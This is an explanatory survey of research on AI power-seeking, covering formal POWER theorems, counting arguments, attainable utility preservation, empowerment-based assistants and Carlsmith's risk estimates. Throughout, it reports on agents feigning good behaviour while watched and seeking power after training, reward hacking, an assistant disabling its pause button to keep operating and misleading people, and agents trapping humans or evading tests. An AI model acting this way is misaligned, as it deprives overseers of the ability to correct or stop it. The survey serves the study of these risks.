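Here π is the network's probability of taking the action, and the ∇ term is the direction to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The reward sets how far to move in that direction. Practical algorithms usually replace the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. This rule does not in itself put a representation of reward into the network or make the network pursue reward.

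Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it won't necessarily try to press the button, because training has strengthened how it handles rubbish and not any plans to press buttons. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward, and he argues that this kind of training probably won't produce one.

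One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents whose goal is reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the environment, training equally favours agents that head for red things. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose goal is genetic fitness.

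He also does not accept that proofs about learning algorithms settle the question. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an optimal policy eventually, but only under conditions that include trying the available actions thoroughly, and a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

This weakens the link between the theorems and trained agents, because a theorem about most reward functions applies to most agents only if an agent's choices depend on its reward function as the theorem assumes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the more traditional view that reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise its expected discounted future rewards. It also predicts that agents will develop a goal of self-preservation, mainly for instrumental reasons.

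That second claim does not depend on the first, and Turner's essay itself relies on instrumental convergence. He argues that a robot that cares about tidiness would avoid pressing its own button because this might change its values, and it would then put less rubbish in the bin. In a note to the essay, the researcher Quintin Pope adds that such a robot would probably want control of the button to protect its values, in which case it would be seeking power without seeking reward.

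Critics replied that the essay's argument applies less well to some systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which search ahead for winning moves and so are much closer to an agent pursuing its objective. Turner has since conceded that a language model already knows what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. He therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

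### Richard Ngo's criticism

In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He gave the example of the optimal policy for a human being, judged by reproductive success. It would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and we can learn nothing from it about how people actually behave. Finding the optimal policy in a realistic environment would take unlimited computation. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which is different from skill even though it gives the same answers in very simple cases.

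He also objected that the goals agents learn may be very different from a sample of reward functions. For example, neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan for consequences. Agents could then do well under almost any training reward without acquiring a reason to gather power.

Turner defended the theorems as a simplified starting point, like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere. He also argued that we can predict some of an agent's behavior without knowing exactly what it will do. For example, we can be sure that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won't let a novice checkmate him in two moves, even if we don't know how he will open. If most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, and people can see this, then a capable agent can see it too, even if it is far from optimal. This explains how an imperfect agent could have the same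 incentive, but it assumes that the agent has goals and makes plans to achieve them, which Ngo questioned.

Turner later changed his mind. He told Ngo that "not listening to you about this point was a serious error", and that it had made his work much less useful. He has written that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on the subject and sometimes imagines retracting one or both papers. He objects to how people apply the theorems and has not withdrawn the proofs.

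He still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions inside an agent that plans. Such an agent has a model of the world, divides possible futures into outcomes using its own concepts, assigns values to those outcomes, and chooses plans by their expected value. For example, an agent that chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce has a utility function over diamonds. The theorem about procedures that depend on expected utility applies directly to such an agent, whatever its training reward was. The theorems do not address whether training a neural network produces an agent like this.

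Despite his criticism of optimal policies, Ngo is concerned about trained ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo and colleagues, 2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that lead to power-seeking. Suppose an agent has an unintended, far-reaching goal and expects its designers to penalise bad behaviour. It will behave well while they are watching. This earns it a high reward, so training strengthens the goal that motivated the good behaviour. Once the agent notices that training is over, it can seek power more openly. This argument doesn't rely on counting reward functions, but it assumes that the agent already has such a goal and understands its situation.

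### What training selects

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls his two papers on power-seeking "irrelevant counting arguments". A counting argument is the inference that training will probably produce a system with some property because more possible systems have that property than lack it. His essay is mainly about the fear that language models will scheme against people, but his objection to counting arguments is more general.

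Turner quotes a comparison by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope with a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training examples would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 attempts. Trained networks generalise in practice, although counting functions would predict that they fail on almost every new sum. Training strongly favours some of the functions that fit the data over others, and counting doesn't account for this. A better argument would have to estimate how likely training is to find each kind of network, which Turner considers much harder.

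The same difficulty affects the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. When the coin in CoinRun was moved, the agent ran to the end of the level. If training picked goals at random, agents would have gone to many different places, because nearly all compatible goals assign arbitrary rewards to unfamiliar states.

Turner made this point to Krakovna with a network trained to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that region and, once there, to look for cheese more strongly. Very few reward functions in the compatible set would lead one to expect this. Turner had predicted it by asking which behaviours the rewards had reinforced.

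Krakovna agreed that the set alone doesn't predict where an agent will go. But she replied that an agent seeking cheese or a corner would still have some reason to keep itself running, so power-seeking might be predictable even when the rest of its behaviour isn't. Her argument preserves the general idea that many goals favour staying on, but the n-to-one majority depends on random selection.

Evidence that training favors some behaviors over others doesn't establish that the favored behaviors are safe. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every example was factually correct, so choosing the right answer and choosing option A fitted the training equally well. The models came to pursue the first position. Further training without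 the bias reversed the change, but unevenly. This is direct evidence that correct feedback can leave a model with an unintended aim, although choosing option A has nothing to do with power.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that the danger can remain even when the desired behaviour fits the training data better than any other. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and training may settle on a simpler pattern that fits almost as well. The mathematics is a proof of concept and doesn't estimate how often this happens. If the argument is right, a preference for simple solutions explains both why networks learn addition and why they might learn a crude version of what people want.

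A mistaken reward can also make power attractive for its own sake. People who design rewards often reward helpful steps as well as the result they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing these means with ends can cause severe misalignment. An environment is vulnerable if the agent can visit highly rewarding states only rarely but can often visit states that are valuable for what they lead to and give well below average reward themselves.

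Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each delivery, can make one delivery every ten steps, and has to spend one of those steps in the charging room. Because charging is useful, its designers add a small bonus, b, for every step in that room. A robot that keeps working averages (10 + b)/10 points per step, while one that never leaves the charging room averages b. Staying there earns more once b is above about 1.11. If a delivery takes 100 steps, a bonus of just over 0.1, about 1% of the delivery reward, is enough.

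Marklund and colleagues leave the question of how this failure appears in real environments to later work. Turner limits his 2024 criticism to systems that people don't deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. A commenter asked him about training capable systems on rewards for outcomes for a very long time, until they learned to pursue particular results in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. He said such an agent might well acquire broad goals, but he did not think it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

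## Does an agent gain power at people's expense, and can it be made not to?

POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its own goals. It doesn't measure control over anyone else, and an agent can gain POWER without making anybody worse off.

Suppose a person shares the robot's building, and each of them has uniform random rewards that depend only on their own position. Anyone in the charging room can choose among four places, which gives a POWER of 4/5. If the robot goes in and leaves the door open, the person can follow and have the same POWER. If the robot locks the door, the person is left with the cupboard, which has a POWER of 1/2. The robot's POWER is 4/5 in both cases, so it gains no POWER by locking the person out.

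The result changes if the person can interfere. Suppose that when the door is open, the person comes in and switches the robot off with probability p. The robot's average POWER with the door open is then 4/5 − 0.3p, so for any p above zero, locking the door is now the power-seeking action. Locking it also reduces the person's POWER by 0.3.

A model of power over people therefore needs to include people with options of their own, and some means by which those options can interfere with the agent, such as a scarce resource or an off switch. Whether the agent then acts against them also depends on how much its goals favour sparing them.

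### Taking resources from people

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. On each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent picks the plan with the highest total utility, summed over the regions' final states.

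An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain why indifference doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the region alone or that any people living there will be safe. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that needs some resources but doesn't permanently use them up, and that produces new resources along the way. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them.

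Suppose a plan produces nothing in the region the agent is indifferent to, and its idle resources would cover a cheap lunch there. The agent can add the cheap lunch without changing what it does anywhere else. The new plan is exactly as good as the old one, since the agent doesn't care what happens in that region. If the new resources also allow something better elsewhere, the agent can do strictly better by taking them.

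The first half of this argument shows only that an agent that already had all the resources it could use would be indifferent between taking more and holding back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. In the model, however, abundance protects people only if the agent runs out of uses for what it could take from them.

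Others have argued that intelligent systems will have to behave ethically because trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. The agent in this model does trade, but only while it gains more by trading than by seizing the resources. Even an agent that cares about the region where people live may interfere with it. For example, if leaving the region intact is worth 10 to the agent and stripping it of resources would add 15 to the value of the other regions, the agent's best plan is to strip it.

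These results depend on how little the people in the model can do. These people are part of a region's state, so they can't make plans, form alliances or retaliate unless the modeller writes such responses into the region's rules. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real space has no such boundaries. The agent also values only final states, so the model has no simple way to represent an objection to theft itself. Tarsney argues that results with such specific assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

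### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos have studied POWER in a limited class of games, where the other player can respond. The simplest case is a two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same amount. Here, a player's power is the best average payoff the player could get, given how the opponent plays.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, neither can do better than break even, so each has a power of 0. If the second player shows heads 70% of the time, the first could always show heads and win 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. The total power in the game rises from 0 to 0.4.

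The same reasoning covers every game of this kind. Each player's best available payoff is at least as high as their actual payoff, so the players' powers add up to at least the fixed total. They add up to exactly that total only if neither player can improve by changing strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In that case, one player can have more power only if the other has less. When someone is making mistakes, the powers add up to more than the fixed total, so one player can gain power without the other losing any.

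Few interactions between people and machines have a fixed total payoff. For example, a map-making robot and its owner may both gain from a better map. The harder cases are those where the person's and the machine's goals are unrelated.

### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two simulated agents in a maze of 31 squares. One stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The calculation has three stages:

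1. The human learns an optimal policy for each of many random reward functions, while the AI merely moves at random.
2. The human's policies are frozen, and the AI learns the best response to each of them under its own random reward functions.
3. For every pair of positions, each agent's POWER is its average future reward when both follow the policies they have learned.

The human's POWER follows the usual formula, except that it replaces optimal value with the discounted reward the human's old policy earns once the AI acts on its own goals. The human's policies were optimal before the AI learned anything, but usually no longer are. Harris and simonsdsuo have the human learn first because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human policies would seem fixed by comparison.

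Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions in the maze. A correlation of 1 would mean that the human's POWER increases linearly with the AI's, while a negative correlation would mean that positions with high POWER for one tend to have low POWER for the other. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so the agents' goals were unrelated.

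| Discount rate | Can the agents share a square? | Correlation between their POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | No | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | Yes | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | No | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases, a pattern Harris and simonsdsuo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". For example, with a discount rate of 0.1, the human's POWER in one square was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more options.

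Forbidding the agents to share a square made the correlation less negative for short-sighted agents and more negative for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, because each blocked the other's way, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Its POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Signs of this ability to trap the human appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

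When the two agents had identical rewards, their POWER was identical too. In a 3 × 3 grid, the human even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914). The human gained from the AI's options because the AI used them to pursue the same goals. With unrelated rewards in the same grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. It rose to zero when the agents had identical rewards about a fifth of the time and independent ones otherwise.

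Much of the conflict arises because the rewards are assigned to pairs of positions, so the human's reward for standing in a square changes whenever the AI moves. "Unrelated goals" therefore means that each agent has strong and arbitrary preferences about where the other one stands. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation across the 961 pairs would be zero. The AI blocking the corridor is better evidence of conflict over something real, because it physically removes options from the human.

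The human's inability to adapt also favours the AI. Harris and simonsdsuo stress that their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study. They describe a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran, and note that real rewards are sparser than the uniform random ones they used. Early tests also suggested that the AI's starting behaviour, which the human learned alongside, affected the results fairly strongly. The correlations describe which positions are valuable to each agent on average, but don't measure how often the AI trapped the human.

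### Penalising changes in the agent's own power

One response is to penalize an agent for changing what it can do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, consider agents whose reward is badly specified. A factory robot might break expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function, and correcting the function afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is meant to keep the agent from doing such damage before anyone notices the mistake.

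The designer supplies the main reward function R, several auxiliary reward functions, and a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. For each auxiliary function, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could collect under that function if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally. The agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ/SCALE(s)) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The sum adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with the baseline. SCALE(s) keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward, and one choice for it is the sum of the Qᵢ under the baseline. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

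For example, suppose the baseline for the robot at the junction is to stay there for one step, and each of four auxiliary functions gives one point per step in a different place. With γ at 0.9, the robot could collect the following amounts.

| Auxiliary goal | Stay at the junction | Enter the charging room | Enter the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Office | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 |
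| Garden | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum of changes from staying | 0 | 10.53 | 22.77 |

The amounts for staying add up to 29.97, so the penalty is about 0.35λ for entering the charging room and 0.76λ for entering the cupboard. Both moves are irreversible, but entering the cupboard closes off more options. The robot will still go to the workshop if the main reward there outweighs the penalty.

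AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that this helps avoid giving the agent a reason to preserve or manipulate particular capabilities. Penalising gains also makes AUP a partial check on power-seeking. An action can't raise the average of the Qᵢ without changing the individual Qᵢ by at least as much on average, so any large gain in general ability carries a large penalty.

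The auxiliary reward functions don't have to resemble what people want. In his thesis, Turner reports tests in small gridworlds where he drew them uniformly at random. The agents still earned their main reward and avoided side effects, even though nobody had specified what counted as a side effect.

However, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that AUP measures only the agent's abilities. The robot in the earlier example, having entered the charging room, can lock the person out. If the person poses no threat to the robot, locking the door doesn't change what the robot can do, so the penalty is zero. If the person might have switched the robot off, locking the door makes the robot better able to achieve the auxiliary goals, so AUP penalises it. AUP therefore protects the person's access to the off switch better than it protects their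 freedom.

A designer could add auxiliary goals about where the person is, but the penalty would then reflect the robot's ability to put the person in various places, not the person's own ability to go there. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) identify a related gap in measures of which states remain reachable. These measures don't change when an assistant makes a person's actions irrelevant but the same states still come about by other means.

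### Rewarding an assistant for widening people's options

The alternative is to measure the person's power and reward the assistant for increasing it, so the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed such an approach, called "assistance via empowerment". Empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of a person's influence on later states, is hard to compute, so they used a substitute, which Heitzig and Potham describe as the variance of the final states that would result if the person acted at random.

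Variance measures how far apart the final states are, not how many there are. If a person is equally likely to end up 10 metres to the left or 10 metres to the right, the variance of their position is 100. If they are equally likely to end up at any of eleven points spaced a metre apart, the variance is only 10. But if the person can choose their final position, they have more empowerment in the second case, about 3.46 bits compared with 1 bit. Later researchers tried other approximations. In 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the number of choices available to another agent, and in 2024, Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate empowerment from examples.

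Yang and colleagues note that this research mostly considered one assistant and one person, or treated other people as opponents. They ask what happens to a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help or harm. They test this in 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square and get a new goal after reaching it. The assistant never learns the bystander's goals.

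Yang and colleagues trained two kinds of assistant. They rewarded one kind for increasing the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other kind inferred the user's goal and received a reward for helping with it. They then added up the bystander's empowerment over each episode, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

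The following table gives the share of layouts in which this happened. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's position put some bystanders at a disadvantage. An assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

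The two objectives differed most strikingly when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements interfered with the inferred goal, and that freezing removed the interference. The assistant based on the user's empowerment had less to gain from freezing, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

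Each percentage is the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, and under the formal definition any drop counts, however small. If training pushed the bystander's empowerment up or down at random, about half of the layouts would show a drop, so the figures between 43% and 61% are hard to interpret on their own. The comparison between 27% and 96% is much stronger evidence, because only the objective differed, while the layouts and the assistant's abilities were the same. It also suggests that more capable assistants need not be worse for bystanders.

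### Sharing power between people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the two people's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested it on the 106 layouts, out of 110, in which an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

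A plain sum has another weakness, which is that it allows the assistant to take everything from one person if another gains enough. The objective that Heitzig and Potham propose puts limits on such trades. They first estimate how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, allowing for the person's mistakes and habits. If Cᵢ is the person's chance of attaining goal i when they try to, their power in bits is

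power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + …).

A person who can reliably reach either of two rooms has 1 bit. If each attempt succeeds only 80% of the time, the person has log₂(0.64 + 0.64), or about 0.36 bits. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more than uncertain ones. (The 2026 version also discounts goals that take longer to reach.)

They then combine different people's power into a single score:

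score = −(2^(−power of person 1) + 2^(−power of person 2) + …).

Suppose two people have 1 bit each, which gives a score of −(1/2 + 1/2) = −1. Taking away the first person's only choice while raising the second person's power to 10 bits would increase the plain sum from 2 bits to 10, but lower the score to about −1.001. No increase in the second person's power could make up for the loss, because the first person's term alone is now −1. Less drastic trades are still possible. According to Heitzig and Potham, if two people each have the same large number of options, the assistant may take one from the first if it gives at least two to the second.

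In their 2025 work, Heitzig and Potham chose these formulas mostly for the incentives they create. Their 2026 work derives much of the form from explicit conditions. One is that transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, must raise the total score. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave the total score unchanged. A third is that some losses must be so large that no gain by an equally powerful person can outweigh them. A big gain can still outweigh a small loss. For example, if two people have 1 bit each, cutting one to 0.9 bits and raising the other to 10 improves the total score from −1 to about −0.54.

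So far there is little experimental support. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from most of the grid. The robot didn't know the person's goal and was rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. There was only one person, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would share power among several people. Heitzig and Potham leave larger tests of the 2026 version to a companion paper.

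### An assistant with reasons to protect itself

Heitzig and Potham also work out what their objective would imply in simple situations. Some of the results are attractive. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could, but people choose badly from long lists. Under their objective, the best number of options is roughly

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option and ζ is the power to which the formula raises each chance of success. With ζ = 2, as above, a person with β = 2 should get about six options and a person with β = 3 about nineteen. The assistant would also ask for confirmation before carrying out orders, especially irreversible ones. In one example, where the person makes an error 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys.

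Other results show that the objective can recreate the problem it was meant to solve. A robot that helps people reach their goals adds to their power, so it has a reason to keep operating. Suppose it has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. Heitzig and Potham find that it would generally leave only the pause button working, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would leave the destroy button working only if it expected that people were very unlikely to use it. It might also disable the pause button if it judged its help valuable enough.

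The assistant might also mislead people about how others are likely to behave if false beliefs would make them coordinate better. And it could become more powerful than the people it serves without aiming to, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. The score counts only human power, so it does not penalize a widening gap between the assistant and people as long as people's own options keep growing.

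Heitzig and Potham reply that these things happen only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. But the robot judges this using its own model of the world. A robot that overestimated its usefulness would be most inclined to disable its pause button when people had the best reason to press it. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

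## Why is power-seeking regarded as among the most worrying tendencies of advanced AI?

An AI that sought power in pursuit of the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, whereas most machine faults do limited damage before someone repairs them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers power-seeking the most salient way for unintended AI behaviour to cause an existential catastrophe (loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation). By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, and he refers readers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version.

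### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. That model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it doesn't qualify because its model covers only the board.

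Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
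| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases the first figure on forecasts of AI progress and the second on his expectation that planning and strategic awareness will help with many tasks people want to automate. He leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do this work instead.

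He finds the third premise harder to judge. He thinks it would be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But developers may only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and they have some control over those. Similarly, a firm doesn't need a contractor who would never steal under any circumstances, because it can pay him for his work and not give him access to its bank account.

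Developers also have reasons not to release a dangerous system, since nobody would buy house-cleaning robots that kept killing people's cats. Carlsmith therefore worries most about systems that behave well enough to be useful. Developers might release them because the systems were hiding their aims, because the developers overestimated their control, or because a competitor was about to release something similar.

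Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first, so the fourth premise also requires that people respond to them inadequately. The fifth premise goes from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human control, which is a very large gap. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion. The sixth premise could fail if the systems that took over went on to create a good future, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely.

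In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad notes that critics could attack this argument at many points, including whether such systems are technically feasible. He himself challenges the reasons for expecting them to seek power.

### What the 5% depends on

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the note announcing the change gives no new figures for the individual premises. In March 2023, he released an abridged text, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, written for the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). In its conclusion, he estimates a more than 10% chance that he will live to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered by AI.

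He acknowledges that these figures are unstable. When he used low and high values for each premise in the 2021 report, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

A longer list of premises also tends to produce a lower product, because people are often reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while six at 60% give less than 5%. Carlsmith tested for this effect by compressing his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original result, although he admits that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

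His figure is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. This is weak confirmation because Shah had commented on earlier drafts of the report, and Carlsmith warns that the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being worried about them.

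Part of the uncertainty is about timing. Carlsmith's estimate would rise to 7.9% if his first premise were certain, and to 9.9% if the first two were. Someone who expects APS systems soon could therefore arrive at almost twice his original estimate while agreeing with him about everything else.

### How power-seeking differs from other faults

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking with a nuclear accident. A power-seeking system might try to spread and to defeat the people containing it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to do either. Four features make this kind of failure stand out, and each has limits.

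**Many different goals could lead an AI to seek power.** While a fault such as misreading road signs depends on particular details of a system, power-seeking could arise from almost any mistaken objective that more power would help to achieve. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim and gives an early example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over the hiders' walls.

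The simulation was simple, and it isn't clear how far the agents planned. No one was trying to discourage them from taking the ramps, either. Training might produce a system that has a bad objective but never considers gaining power to achieve it. Carlsmith allows for this but suspects it would be hard to bring about. Such a system would have to understand how power works and still overlook it every time it would help.

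**Power-seeking gives a system a reason to resist correction and hide its aims.** Engineers usually find faults by testing, but a system that understands a test may behave well to pass it. Something similar can happen without understanding. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria randomised the test so that they couldn't easily recognise it, they evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up reproduction, so some of them still passed.

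*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges part of this reasoning by arguing that a rational agent has no general need to preserve its goals. Rationality about means requires an agent to take the necessary steps towards a goal it has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it. Suppose engineers offer to turn a chess-playing robot into a draughts-playing one. If the robot accepts, it plays chess while it wants to play chess and draughts while it wants to play draughts, so it never neglects a goal it has at the time.

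This objection is about goal preservation, so a robot that still wants to play chess still has a reason to avoid being destroyed. The objection also does not rule out a robot that chooses actions by predicting how many games of chess will follow. That robot would refuse the offer, whether or not rationality requires it to choose this way.

**The harm grows with the system's abilities.** A system that seeks power can use each new ability to get more power. If the contractor becomes good enough at hacking, for example, withholding the bank password no longer protects the firm. A faulty system that doesn't seek power can also do a lot of damage, but only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene.

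Some power-seeking is fairly harmless. Carlsmith mentions a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions. Better AI could also help people guard against power-seeking, since they can use trustworthy systems to monitor other systems. Whether greater ability makes the problem worse therefore depends partly on whether monitoring keeps up.

**Power-seeking by AI may be impossible to undo.** Aeroplanes became safe after many crashes, each of which did limited harm. Carlsmith thinks an engineered virus is a better comparison for power-seeking AI, because it spreads after it escapes and becomes harder to stop. Storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would require far higher safety standards than people use for bridges or planes, because they would have no chance to learn from a failure.

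Irreversible harm also doesn't require a power-seeking agent, since viruses can cause it. People may get useful warnings from weaker systems before a failure becomes irreversible. But these warnings could stop if a system with long-term goals behaved well for years after deployment because it expected that an early attempt to gain power would fail.

### When would seeking power be worth it?

An AI can have a reason to seek power without having enough reason to do it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says that people are often vague about the step from the first to the second, as he was in earlier work. He sets out the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", meaning that it would try to gain or keep power in harmful ways that its designers did not intend.

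| Condition | Example of a system that does not meet it |
|---|---|
| It can plan, and planning drives its behaviour | A language model that can write a good plan but does not choose its words by predicting their effects |
| It carries out its plans consistently | An agent that keeps abandoning one project for another |
| It considers plans that involve going rogue | An assistant that is sent for coffee and never thinks of taking over the world to make sure of getting it |
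| It cares about outcomes in the world | A system that cares only about following a set of rules |
| It cares about them over a long enough period | An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and no interest in what happens afterwards |
| Going rogue is its best option overall | An agent that would probably be caught and does well by cooperating |

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of the first five conditions, and that developers will tend to build systems that meet them. A system that can run a company has to plan, stick to its plans and pursue particular results. The case for long-term goals is weaker. Some tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio, take years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build a system whose goals extend over the entire future. He also expects that people could get much useful work from systems that don't meet all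 of these conditions.

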